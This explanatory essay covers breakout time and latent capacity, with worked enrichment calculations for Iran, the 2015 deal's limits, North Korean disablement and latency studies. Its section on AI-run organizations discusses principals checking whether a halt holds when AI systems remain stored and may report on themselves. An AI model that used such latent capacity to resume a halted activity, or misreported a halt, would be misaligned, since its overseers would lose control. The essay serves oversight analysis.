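# Breakout time and latent capacity: measuring how reversible a halt remains

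## What a halted organization still has

Breakout time and latent capacity are two measures of how easily a stopped activity could start again. Both come from the study of nuclear weapons programs, where a country with no bomb and no active bomb program can still be a few weeks or a few years away from having a bomb. The same worry applies to any organization that is ordered to stop an activity but keeps some of the means to do it.

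Two hypothetical chemical plants made the same restricted compound, and both have fully obeyed an order to stop. At the staffed plant, operators closed the valves on Friday, but the tanks are full, everyone is on full pay and the supply contracts are still running, so production could restart tomorrow. The empty plant has sold its equipment, let its chemists go and lost its permits, and its owners would need three years to restore its former capacity. An inspector who checked only whether production had stopped would find no difference between the two.

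### The terms and the test

A halt is an ordered stop to a defined activity, whether or not the organization keeps the means to continue it. The principal is the person or body entitled to give the order, such as a board, a ministry or a commander. Latent capacity is whatever the halted organization keeps and could use to resume, such as stocks, equipment, people, records, code, contracts and permissions. Breakout time is the shortest time in which the organization could reach a stated result if it decided to resume now.

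That stated result is the end point, and a breakout time means very little without one. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, calculated that a secret plant of about 3,100 centrifuges could make the fuel for five bombs in roughly two weeks if it were already built and supplied with Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Estimates from before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 put the time needed to turn fuel into a working warhead at anything from a few months to two years. Two analysts who agree on the facts can therefore give very different breakout times for the same country if one measures to the fuel and the other to the warhead.

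Response time is how long the principal, or an inspector, needs to detect a restart, decide what to do and stop it. The difference between the two times is the safety margin:

safety margin = breakout time − response time

A halt is secure only if breakout time exceeds response time. If breakout time is shorter, a restart would succeed before anyone could stop it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an inspector visits both plants every 30 days, the board needs 14 days to meet and decide, and cutting off the power takes another 7. In the worst case, a restart just after a visit, the response time is 51 days. The empty plant, with a breakout time of three years, has a margin of about 1,044 days. The staffed plant, with a breakout time of one day, has a margin of minus 50. A meter that reports production to the board daily would cut detection from 30 days to one and response time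 to 22 days, but the staffed plant's margin would still be minus 21. Better monitoring alone cannot make that margin positive, because the board takes longer to decide than the plant takes to restart. Either the board must act much faster or someone must lengthen the breakout time by taking something out of the plant.

The test is about as old as nuclear arms control. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that any workable control plan would need, among other things, reliable danger signals that would "flash early enough" for other nations to act.

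### Where the measures come from

In the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard and colleagues observed that developing atomic energy for peaceful use and developing it for bombs are, over much of their course, "interchangeable and interdependent". Both use the same ore, the same specialists and many of the same plants. A country that swears off bombs can therefore keep most of what it would need to build them, and its neighbors have only its word that it won't. The report concluded that inspection alone could not provide enough assurance, and proposed that an international authority own the dangerous plants. Any nation that mined uranium on its own would then be in violation whatever its reasons, so inspectors would not have to guess at its motives.

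Governments did not adopt the plan, and national programs spread. A stopped program can be very close to a bomb because the machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 percent. To raise the share, operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis with slightly more uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share very little, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade (174 is a usual number in Iran).

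Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done at low enrichment levels. Specialists measure this work in separative work units. By Iran Watch's figures, fuel for five bombs takes about 19,460 units starting from natural uranium, 5,990 starting from a 5 percent stock, and only 560 starting from a 60 percent stock. A country that switches off its centrifuges but keeps a 5 percent stock therefore still has more than two-thirds of the work behind it, and with a 60 percent stock it has about 97 percent.

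Plutonium, the other bomb fuel, builds up in uranium inside a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically. North Korea built its Yongbyon complex around this route.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check both routes. They measure material, attach seals, install cameras and take samples to verify that a government's declarations are correct and complete. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, point out that the agency has no routine mandate to investigate warhead design, missiles or military preparations. It monitors fuel because fuel is the hardest ingredient to get and the easiest to count. For the same reason, breakout estimates, including those behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, usually count only the time needed to get the fuel.

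Ariel Levite, later a senior official at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, did the most to develop the idea that a government might deliberately stop short of building nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s had expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, but far fewer appeared. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite argued that many governments had reversed course or held back, largely because the United States had created a political climate that rewarded restraint, and that some of them might one day resume. Others, he argued, were hedging, which means maintaining, or appearing to maintain, a workable option to build weapons within several weeks to a few years. His main example was Japan, which has a full civilian nuclear fuel industry and a large stock of plutonium.

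There is no settled definition of latency. Bowen and Moran (2014), in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, define hedging as "nuclear latency with intent". Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capability that accumulates unplanned, as a by-product, and add a "threshold" category for states that have deliberately come within three to six months of a device. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a report on a 2014 workshop in Washington, describes latency more broadly as possession of many or all of the materials, facilities and skills for a weapon, including tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and never fully write down. The broad sense suits a halted organization best, because full tanks shorten a restart by the same amount whether the owner left them full as a hedge or by oversight.

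### Three things breakout time does not measure

Breakout time measures how soon a halted organization could resume, not how long it took to stop. Operators can shut down a reactor in seconds, but the speed of the shutdown does not indicate how soon they could restart it. If anything, a faster halt is easier to reverse, because the quickest way to stop is usually to switch everything off and leave it in place.

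It also doesn't measure how much has stopped. Completeness measures that, as the share of the order's requirements the organization has met, and both chemical plants score 100 percent on production. Whether kept capacity should count against completeness is a separate dispute. A plant that still runs one small line but has no raw material left could easily be further from full production than an idle plant with full tanks.

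The most damaging mistake is to confuse breakout time with how likely the organization is to resume. Japan has had much of the necessary technology since the 1970s and, by Levite and Dalton's estimate, could probably build a weapon within months, but it has not built one and there is little public evidence that it plans to. Participants in Pilat's workshop recognized that latency alone is not evidence of intentions, but analysts have often forgotten this. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence analysts repeatedly inferred a desire for weapons from nuclear activity when there was little or no such desire.

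Some definitions of latency mix capability with intent. The thesis *Nuclear Weapons Latency* defines it as the expected time to a deliverable weapon, taking into account the state's motivations, although its simulation assumes the state has already decided to go ahead. Mixing the two is risky for a principal, because a long estimate might mean that the equipment is gone or only that the current managers don't want to restart, and managers can be replaced quickly.

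### A ladder of halts

Halts differ in how much capacity they remove. Proposals for North Korea usually follow a fixed order. The Stimson Center's *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* gives a typical sequence, in which the country freezes production, commits to ending it permanently, then disables and dismantles the plants. Four levels are enough to describe halts in general.

1. Stopped: work ceases and everything stays where it is. Iran ended its coordinated weapons program in 2003 but, according to files that Israeli intelligence obtained, kept a team of experts together.
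2. Sealed and monitored: inspectors put seals and cameras on the idle equipment, as they did at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States.
3. Disabled: crews remove or break enough parts to impose a minimum delay. In 2007 the American negotiator Christopher Hill said, as World Nuclear News reported, that a restart at Yongbyon should take at least a year.
4. Dismantled: crews take the plant apart and remove its material. 38 North's *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon* (2019) sets out what this would involve there, including keeping the former operators out of the weapons program.

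The second rung adds almost nothing to breakout time, since anyone can cut a seal. It shortens detection time, and so response time. Writing about the 1994 arrangement in *Verifiably, Irreversibly Halting Operations at Yongbyon*, Albright (2004) noted that a freeze contains no step that makes the stop irreversible. North Korea had already demonstrated this. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and, as USIP (the United States Institute of Peace) notes, rapidly restarted the reactor and the reprocessing plant in 2003. Detection worked, but the other governments that knew what was happening did not stop it.

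Disablement was meant to fix this by making a restart slower, and it partly did. Kim (2008), in *N. Korea Could Restart Nuclear Reactor Operation*, reported an estimate from Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford professor who had just visited the site, that North Korea would need 6 to 18 months to regain its old rate of about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, depending on how far the disablement work went. The lower end of that range falls short of Hill's target. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a report written while disablement was still under way, said the reprocessing plant would take only months to restore. Parts of one site can therefore be on different rungs, and a single label for the whole complex hides which parts could restart soonest.

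How drastic a step looks is also a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse. In 2008 North Korea publicly demolished the cooling tower of its main reactor. When diplomacy broke down, TIME reports, engineers restarted the reactor by pumping in water from a nearby river. This was quick because the sensitive equipment, such as the furnaces for making fuel, was still close at hand. Losing a cooling tower delays a restart only until engineers find another way to cool the reactor.

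### Why the principals of AI-run organizations need the measure

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the routine decisions. Its principals are still people, such as owners, ministers or officers. If they order it to stop something and it stops, they can see that output has ceased and spending has dropped, but they cannot tell from this whether the organization resembles the staffed plant or the empty one.

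Inspectors of nuclear programs have the same difficulty, despite far more practice. The June 2025 strikes damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but Iran Watch still could not settle on one restart time. The estimate depended on how much uranium and how many centrifuges Iran could recover, which could not be judged from the damage to the plants. If most of the uranium and some of the centrifuges were recoverable, Iran could make fuel for a small arsenal in under a month once it had set up secret sites. If little or nothing was recoverable, it could take several years.

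It is unclear how far the analogy applies. Participants in Pilat's workshop discussed whether corporations can have latent capability and reached no consensus. But there are reasons to expect the problem to be worse in an AI-run organization. When a human workforce stops, people gradually take other jobs, which makes the halt harder to reverse, whereas AI systems in storage remain available. The principals may also depend on those systems for reports on whether the halt is holding.

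A halted organization can be restarted even if its agents are obedient. For example, a purchasing unit run by AI agents might be halted on Monday with its passwords, supplier accounts and budget left in place. An intruder, or a new manager who misreads the halt order, could restart it with one instruction. If the principal reads the activity log once a week, the first purchase orders could reach suppliers days before anyone notices.

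## How breakout time is calculated

Uranium enrichment is unusual among restart problems because analysts can largely calculate breakout time with a formula. The inputs are how much enriched uranium a country wants, what material it would start from, and how much work its centrifuges do in a day.

### The formula

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and puts out two. The product has a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the waste has a smaller one. No uranium vanishes inside the plant, so the feed weighs as much as the product and the waste together, and the same holds for the uranium-235 alone. If F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, and xF, xP and xW are their shares of uranium-235, then:

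F = P + W

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

Together these equations give the feed needed for a given amount of product:

F = P · (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

Mass alone does not measure effort. For that, specialists use a value function that the physicist Paul Dirac introduced in 1941:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets closer to being pure in either one. The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

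work = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

With masses in kilograms, the answer comes out in separative work units (SWU). The time follows by division:

time = work required ÷ work per day

*SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein, 2009) recounts how Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls derived the value function in 1942. They reasoned that a machine achieves something only when it separates two unlike molecules. The proportion of unlike pairs in a mixture depends on x(1 − x), so they divided by that factor. Everyone uses the resulting formula, but Bernstein could not see why this reasoning should apply to a centrifuge, which does not handle molecules in pairs.

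He also warns that it gives only the minimum work, and real machines do worse. Bernstein (2010), in *Another Dirac*, put the theoretical limit for the kind of centrifuge Iran was then using at about five SWU a year, and its actual output at half that at most. Iran Watch, using production data from Iran's plant at Natanz, gives an average of about 0.8 SWU a year. Using the theoretical limit would make the estimated breakout time about six times too short, so measured output is a much better figure to use.

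### A worked example

Iran Watch's secret plant, the one that could fuel five bombs in about two weeks, has 3,132 centrifuges of three models. The 1,392 IR-2m and 1,044 IR-4 machines would each do about 4 SWU a year, and the 696 IR-6 machines about 6.6:

(1,392 × 4) + (1,044 × 4) + (696 × 6.6) = 14,337.6 SWU a year, or about 39.3 a day

The target is 100 kilograms of uranium gas at 90 percent, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste. The IAEA describes Iran's stocks as enriched "up to" 5 or 60 percent, so Iran Watch counts them as 4.5 and 54 percent. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 2.780 for the 5 percent stock. Starting from that stock:

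feed = 100 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.045 − 0.003) = 2,135.7 kg

waste = 2,135.7 − 100 = 2,035.7 kg

work = (100 × 1.758) + (2,035.7 × 5.771) − (2,135.7 × 2.780) ≈ 5,987 SWU

time = 5,987 ÷ 39.28 ≈ 152.4 days, which Iran Watch rounds up to 153

The same steps give the other two cases:

| Starting material | Feed needed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent stock | 167 | 560 | 15 |
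| 5 percent stock | 2,136 | 5,987 | 153 |
| Natural uranium | 22,425 | 19,464 | 496 |

The plant is identical in all three rows, so the starting material alone changes the time by a factor of 33. Bernstein compares the job to finding needles in a haystack, which is easier when there is less hay. Halving the number of machines roughly doubles all three times.

Breakout time also depends on the concentration of uranium-235 left in the waste. In Bernstein's example, which starts from natural uranium, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 percent cuts the work per kilogram of product from 232 to 172 SWU. The plant then needs more than twice as much feed, but an operator with plenty of uranium and little time might accept that.

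Iran Watch's times leave out building the site, installing the centrifuges and preparing them to run, which is their biggest omission. Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the year after, according to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. At the faster rate, installing a plant's 3,132 centrifuges would take about six months, while the enrichment would take 15 days. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a CSIS analysis published after the June 2025 strikes, uses a higher rate of about 6.3 cascades a month, at which the plant's 18 cascades would still take almost three months.

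Iran Watch also leaves out the time needed to retrieve the uranium, convert any that is not already gas, and turn the product into weapons. It makes no separate allowance for machines that break, and it presents its figures as theoretical minimums.

### Working backwards: the 2015 Iran deal

Analysts normally calculate breakout time from the enrichment plant a country has. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead chose a breakout time and worked out what size of plant would produce it. A former American nuclear security official explained in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) that the US team was instructed to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more, compared with an official estimate of two to three months before the deal. Breakout time here meant the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for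 one bomb, for which the IAEA's benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Two figures are enough for a rough version of the reverse calculation. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, by a Washington Institute estimate, and Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, did at most about 1 SWU a year. For the work to take a year, Iran could therefore run about 5,000 IR-1s, and the deal allowed 5,060. In Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, the time is also roughly inversely proportional to the number of machines: 9,000 would take 6.8 months, 6,104 would take 10 months and 5,060 would take a year. By the same rule, Iran would need about 13 times the capacity to cut the time from a year to four weeks with the same stock of uranium, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability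 While Complying with the Deal?*

Limiting the centrifuges would not have been enough. By the Washington Institute's estimate, Iran could cut the time for 9,000 machines from six or seven months to three by feeding in the 3.5 percent uranium it already had. The negotiators therefore limited the uranium as well. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the terms in spring 2015, included these:

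- Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of them IR-1s, and for 10 years would enrich with only 5,060.
- For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent.
- For 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, down from about 10,000.
- It would put its surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring and use them only as replacements.

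The former official compares the limits to sliders. Negotiators could have allowed Iran more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges without changing the breakout time. Experts from the US Department of Energy and its laboratories evaluated the proposals, according to an official statement that USIP reproduces. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a New York Times report that the United States had its own cascade of IR-1 centrifuges to test its assumptions.

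The one-year breakout time was meant to give other governments time to respond. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a republished op-ed, argues that a year might not be enough, because the United States would first have to convince Russia, China and others that Iran was breaking the deal, which could take months. New sanctions would then need time to hurt. Negotiators could not shorten this response time by limiting centrifuges.

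### Did the limits deliver a year?

Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas accepted the official arithmetic but disputed its inputs. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, a blog post from July 2015, he cut the official estimate from a year to three months. He first halved it to six months because he thought Iran could make a bomb with about half the official amount of material. He then cut it to four because Iran could convert some of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent from solid form back into gas. He cut it to three because Iran could reinstall centrifuges from storage, starting with 1,000 second-generation machines that would nearly double its capacity.

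Kuperman had made the same points in a newspaper op-ed, and Graham Allison and Gary Samore replied in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. They wrote that a country's first bomb would probably need more material than one built by experts, and that the deal would make Iran dilute or export the solid uranium. They also wrote that reassembling the stored machines would take weeks or months, and that inspectors would notice immediately.

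Kuperman's point about the amount of material only slightly weakens the case for the deal. If Iran needed only half as much, the pre-deal estimate of two to three months would also have been too long, and the deal would still have multiplied the breakout time by about the same factor. The final terms largely dealt with the solid uranium by capping the whole stock at the equivalent of 300 kilograms of gas. In January 2019, while Iran was still complying, the US director of national intelligence gave an estimate similar to the original one of a year.

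The stored centrifuges were a more serious problem. The Brookings author, who had worked on an earlier US fact sheet about the negotiations, agreed that Iran would use them in a breakout but pointed out that machines tend to break if crews install them too fast. *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter post, calculates the timeline month by month, assuming Iran adds two cascades of IR-1s a month, somewhat slower than its pace in 2012 and 2013. Iran then has enough low-enriched uranium after seven months and needs almost two more to finish, for a total of about nine. A year was therefore a reasonable estimate for the machines Iran could legally run but probably too long as a strict minimum.

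The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because the deal let Iran expand enrichment after the first decade. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13.

Breakout time fell much sooner, after the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits in May 2019. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard estimated it at 3.8 months as of late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. By September 2023 Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Albright's institute put the time at 12 days, as Bernard reported in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*. Shortly before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence estimated one to two weeks.

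Restoring the old limits would not have restored the one-year breakout time, because by then Iran had many better centrifuges to put into storage. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, from the advocacy group JINSA, estimated that a revived deal on the original terms would give only 4.8 to 6.5 months. Albright's institute estimated five to six months if Iran stored the advanced machines instead of destroying them, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. This made Kuperman's objection much stronger than it had been in 2015.

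### Where the clock stops, and who is watching

All these estimates cover only the time Iran would need to produce the material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association reports that former US officials have estimated the remaining work on a weapon at about a year. According to a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, Iran would need six months to produce the material but about two years to build a bomb.

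Before the 2025 strikes, American analysts thought Iran would need at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought it could build a crude device in 15 days. CSIS attributes the gap partly to these different end points. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* describes US weapon timelines that end at a third point, a device suitable for a test explosion. Adding the time needed to produce the material to the time needed to build the weapon can overstate the total, because a country can prepare the other parts of a weapon while it enriches uranium.

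One bomb is a questionable end point for the calculation. Both Brookings and the Arms Control Association doubt that Iran would break out for just one, because a single untested weapon would invite attack without providing much of a deterrent. A higher target lengthens the estimate considerably. Starting from natural uranium, Iran Watch's plant would need only about 100 days to produce enough material for one bomb, but 496 days for five.

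The standard calculation assumes Iran would use all its available material and machines, including those under inspection. Working only at secret sites would take much longer, the former official told Defense One. Yet American intelligence considered the secret route more likely, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. FPRI (2015), a foreign policy think tank, argued that the inspections then under negotiation would be too weak to verify that Iran had no appreciable stock of undeclared centrifuges.

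A slower restart can be more dangerous than a faster one if inspectors detect it later. Suppose governments need two months to act once they know. If an open breakout takes three months and inspectors notice it at once, governments can act with a month to spare. If a secret breakout takes ten months and goes unnoticed for nine, they are a month too late. For a similar reason, a Washington Institute monograph defines breakout broadly enough to include early signs, such as the diversion of highly enriched uranium to an unmonitored site, rather than only evidence of bomb-making.

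### What if the program is badly run?

Breakout estimates are often worst cases, giving the time Iran would need if nearly everything went right. The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks such estimates have badly misled governments. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years, although the technology had become more widely available.

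Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists work well when their superiors respect their professional judgment, and that many of the later programs belonged to rulers who preferred to bully them. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had taken over Iraq's program, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team leader thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. The son-in-law gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Hymans thinks a motivated, professional team with the same equipment could probably have built a bomb within a couple of years. Libya bought its equipment on the black market, and inspectors later found much of it still in packing crates. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*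 similarly concludes that dictators who weaken state institutions to protect themselves then lack the means to manage a complex technical program.

Forecasts that ignored all this did poorly. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted that Iran would get nuclear weapons by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Hymans advises policymakers to heavily discount any estimate that ignores the quality of management.

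Other scholars doubt that management explains so much. The reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) praised the book in which Hymans develops the argument, but two had substantial objections. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union ran the second most efficient program in history under the kind of regime that Hymans expects to fail. Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. He thought Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry mattered more than Hymans allowed.

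The missed forecasts are also weaker evidence than they look. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran could build a bomb but had not decided to, so the absence of a bomb does not show that Iran tried and failed.

Hymans's averages are also hard to apply to a halt because they run from the launch of a project to its first bomb, whereas a restart begins with people who may already have made the mistakes of a first attempt. By Hymans's count, Iran needed 25 years to begin accumulating 20 percent uranium. About a decade later, with working cascades and a large stock, it was a week or two from weapons-grade material. Poor management should delay tasks that an organization has never completed more than tasks it was doing routinely when it stopped.

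Planners still have good reason to want the minimum breakout time, because someone deciding how often to inspect needs a time that a restart cannot beat, and counting on the other side's incompetence would be reckless. Kuperman relied on this argument in the Belfer Center post, saying there was enough reason to worry because the world "could not rule out" an Iranian bomb after three months.

But a minimum is a poor forecast, and treating it as one can do harm. The Arms Control Association warns that governments may use a short breakout time to justify a military strike. According to Hymans, Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor pushed Saddam into a dedicated weapons project and motivated his scientists to work on it. Analysts should therefore give both a minimum time for setting inspection schedules and an expected time for judging the urgency of the danger.

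### The critical path

The former official in Defense One calls the production of bomb material "the long pole in the tent", meaning the task that holds up everything else. Project planners have a more exact concept, the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks where each must finish before the next can start. This chain determines how long the whole job takes, because the other tasks can proceed at the same time.

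The method works for any halted organization, including those with nothing like the SWU formula. An analyst chooses the end point and lists every task that stands between the organization and that result. Each task gets a duration and a note of which other tasks must come first. If the organization has already done a task and the halt has not undone it, its duration is zero. Then, for each task:

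earliest finish = duration + the latest finish among the tasks it depends on

The earliest finish of the last task is the breakout time.

Take a chemical plant somewhere between the staffed plant and the empty one. Its owners kept the equipment but drained the tanks, let the operators go and allowed the permit to lapse. The durations here are invented:

| Task | Days | Must wait for | Earliest finish |
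|---|---|---|---|
| Buy raw material | 20 | nothing | day 20 |
| Renew the permit | 60 | nothing | day 60 |
| Hire operators | 45 | nothing | day 45 |
| Train operators | 30 | hiring | day 75 |
| Recommission equipment | 25 | training | day 100 |
| Make the first batch | 5 | all of the above | day 105 |

The tasks add up to 185 days of work, but the breakout time is only 105 days because the plant can buy raw material and get the permit while it hires and trains operators. The critical path runs through hiring and training, so the breakout time is still 105 days if the principal cancels the supply contracts and buying raw material then takes 60 days instead of 20.

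If the owners had kept trained operators on the payroll, recommissioning would finish on day 25. The permit would then be the slowest task, and the breakout time would be 65 days. But managers willing to defy a halt order may not wait for a permit either. Without it they could have the first batch in 30 days, so an analyst who wants a true minimum should leave out any task that is only a legal requirement.

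The critical path can also change. In 2015 the negotiators had good reason to concentrate on enrichment. By early 2025, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran could have produced material for several bombs within a week, while building the warheads would probably have taken up to six months. Analysts who counted only the time needed to produce the material therefore left out most of the time remaining.

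## Whether latent capacity leads to resumption

Breakout time starts when somebody decides to go ahead, and most countries that could have built nuclear weapons never made that decision. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that acquired the capacity between 1939 and 2012, of which only 10 built a bomb. That rate of about one in three depends heavily on what counts as capacity and on why each country acquired it, which limits its use as a forecast of whether a halted organization will resume.

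### Counting plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach count plants that enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor. They listed a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and they ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued the technology. They identified 241 plants. In their statistical work, a country without nuclear weapons is latent in any year when it operates at least one such plant.

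The rule is easy to apply but crude. About 40 percent of the plants were laboratory-sized, so Yugoslavia, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium, counts the same as Japan. Matthew Fuhrmann's later book distinguishes between levels of capacity. According to a short review by Lodgaard, 13 countries got no further than gram quantities, 10 could make enough for at least one bomb but did not arm, and another 10 armed. If only the last two groups count as capable, the share that armed rises from about 30 percent to 50 percent. If all 69 countries with a research reactor count, it falls to 14 percent.

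Older indices scored a country's general industry instead. Stephen Meyer's 1984 index combined ten indicators, including steel production, nitric acid production and the supply of physicists, and other political scientists later adapted it. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that one adapted version gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001, though none could make bomb fuel. Such an index is better for judging whether a country could build a plant from nothing than for estimating how soon it could have a bomb.

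### Simulating the time to a weapon

The Texas A&M thesis *Nuclear Weapons Latency* measures latency as a length of time, so a country with more latency here is further from a bomb. Its software uses a Petri net, which NSSPI (2021), the university's nuclear security center, describes as a diagram of places, transitions and arcs. A place is a condition, such as having uranium gas in stock. A transition is an activity, such as enriching the gas, and the arcs show which conditions each activity needs and which it produces. An activity can start only when all the conditions it needs hold, and the software then draws the activity's duration at random from a plausible range. Each run ends when the country has a deliverable weapon, and many runs together give a spread of possible times.

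When task durations are random, a critical path calculated from their averages tends to be too short. Suppose a country must finish two tasks in parallel, and each is independently equally likely to take 6 months or 12. Each takes 9 months on average, but the country has to wait for the slower one, which takes 12 months in three cases out of four, so the average wait is 10.5 months. If finishing either task is enough, the average wait falls to 7.5 months.

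For Iran, the researchers based durations on each plant's reported capacity where they knew it, and otherwise on the history of Pakistan's program. According to NSSPI's *The Nuclear Weapons Latency Value of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the 2015 deal's cuts in uranium and centrifuges produced a "sizable increase" in the time Iran would need. For South Korea, the thesis found that adding either of two reprocessing methods, or especially commercial enrichment, would shorten the time. In Pakistan, A.Q. Khan, who led the centrifuge effort, changed the country's route to the bomb but may have made little difference to how long it took. Blocking one route may likewise gain a principal very little time if another is about as fast.

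The thesis also checked the tool against the Manhattan Project and South Africa's program. *Nuclear Weapons Latency Calculation to Verify the Historical India Case* (Nurym, 2021) applied it to India's 1974 test, and NSSPI calls the results "reasonably accurate". These checks are fairly weak, because a modeler who already knows when a program succeeded can choose durations that fit. The tool is probably more reliable for comparing policies, because an error in a shared duration affects both sides of the comparison. *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool* (Charlton) also recommends this use.

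The developers also wanted the estimate to reflect motivation. According to an early description of the *Nuclear Weapons Latency* project, the tool would account for a state's willingness to spend its resources and simulate its choice among routes. The finished version can score the routes on several attributes and pick the most attractive, which requires many more assumptions. But motivation affects only the choice of route, so the tool still gives an estimate in months or years for a country with no interest in a bomb. The political scientist Scott Sagan also defines the latency question conditionally, as how quickly governments could develop a weapon "if they chose to do so".

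### The selection problem

Governments that want nuclear weapons build enrichment or reprocessing plants to make the material for them. Fuhrmann and Tkach count 31 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing, of which 22 did so at least partly for military purposes and 21 built at least one plant in secret. Many of these governments were interested in a bomb before they had any capacity, so their later pursuit of one is poor evidence that capacity leads to pursuit.

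An invented example shows how misleading the correlation can be. Of 100 governments, 20 want a bomb and 80 do not. Eighteen of the 20 build enrichment plants, and 9 of those succeed in making a weapon. Twelve of the other 80 build plants to fuel their reactors and never consider making a weapon. Thirty percent of the governments with plants have armed and none of the others have, but owning a plant did not make any government want a bomb. Removing the plants would still have prevented the bombs, because the plants were necessary to make them. But an analyst who gave each of the 12 civilian owners a 30 percent chance of arming would greatly overestimate the risk.

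Splitting the real countries by the purpose of their plants is less informative than it looks. All 10 countries that armed are among the 22 with military plants, so 45 percent of that group armed and none of the other nine did. But the dataset classifies a plant as military if it made bomb material or was meant to. If one of the nine had used a civilian plant to make bomb material, it would have moved into the military group, so the zero is partly a result of the classification rule.

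Old cases may also be a poor guide to new ones. Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) studies how the causes of proliferation have changed over time. Hymans found that later weapons projects failed far more often than those begun before 1970, and a single rate for 1939 to 2012 mixes the two periods.

### Whether unused capacity pays

A government that gains influence from holding latent capacity has a reason to leave it unused. If the capacity brings sanctions or air strikes, the government may give it up or hurry to finish.

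Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latency deters attack, using data on pairs of countries for each year from 1945 to 2000. With other factors held at their averages, a latent country was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a militarized dispute, which can involve threats or shows of force as well as fighting. Latent countries also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for active bomb programs. The researchers called their findings "far from definitive".

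Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark used the same dataset, extended the period to 2012 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Good Authority's *The Iran nuclear deal isn't so great for Iran*, they report little evidence that latent states are less likely to be attacked, or that latency helps them win concessions in the crises they start. Latent states did receive less economic and military aid, and they may face more sanctions. The deterrent effect isn't reliable, since two teams using largely the same data disagree about whether it exists.

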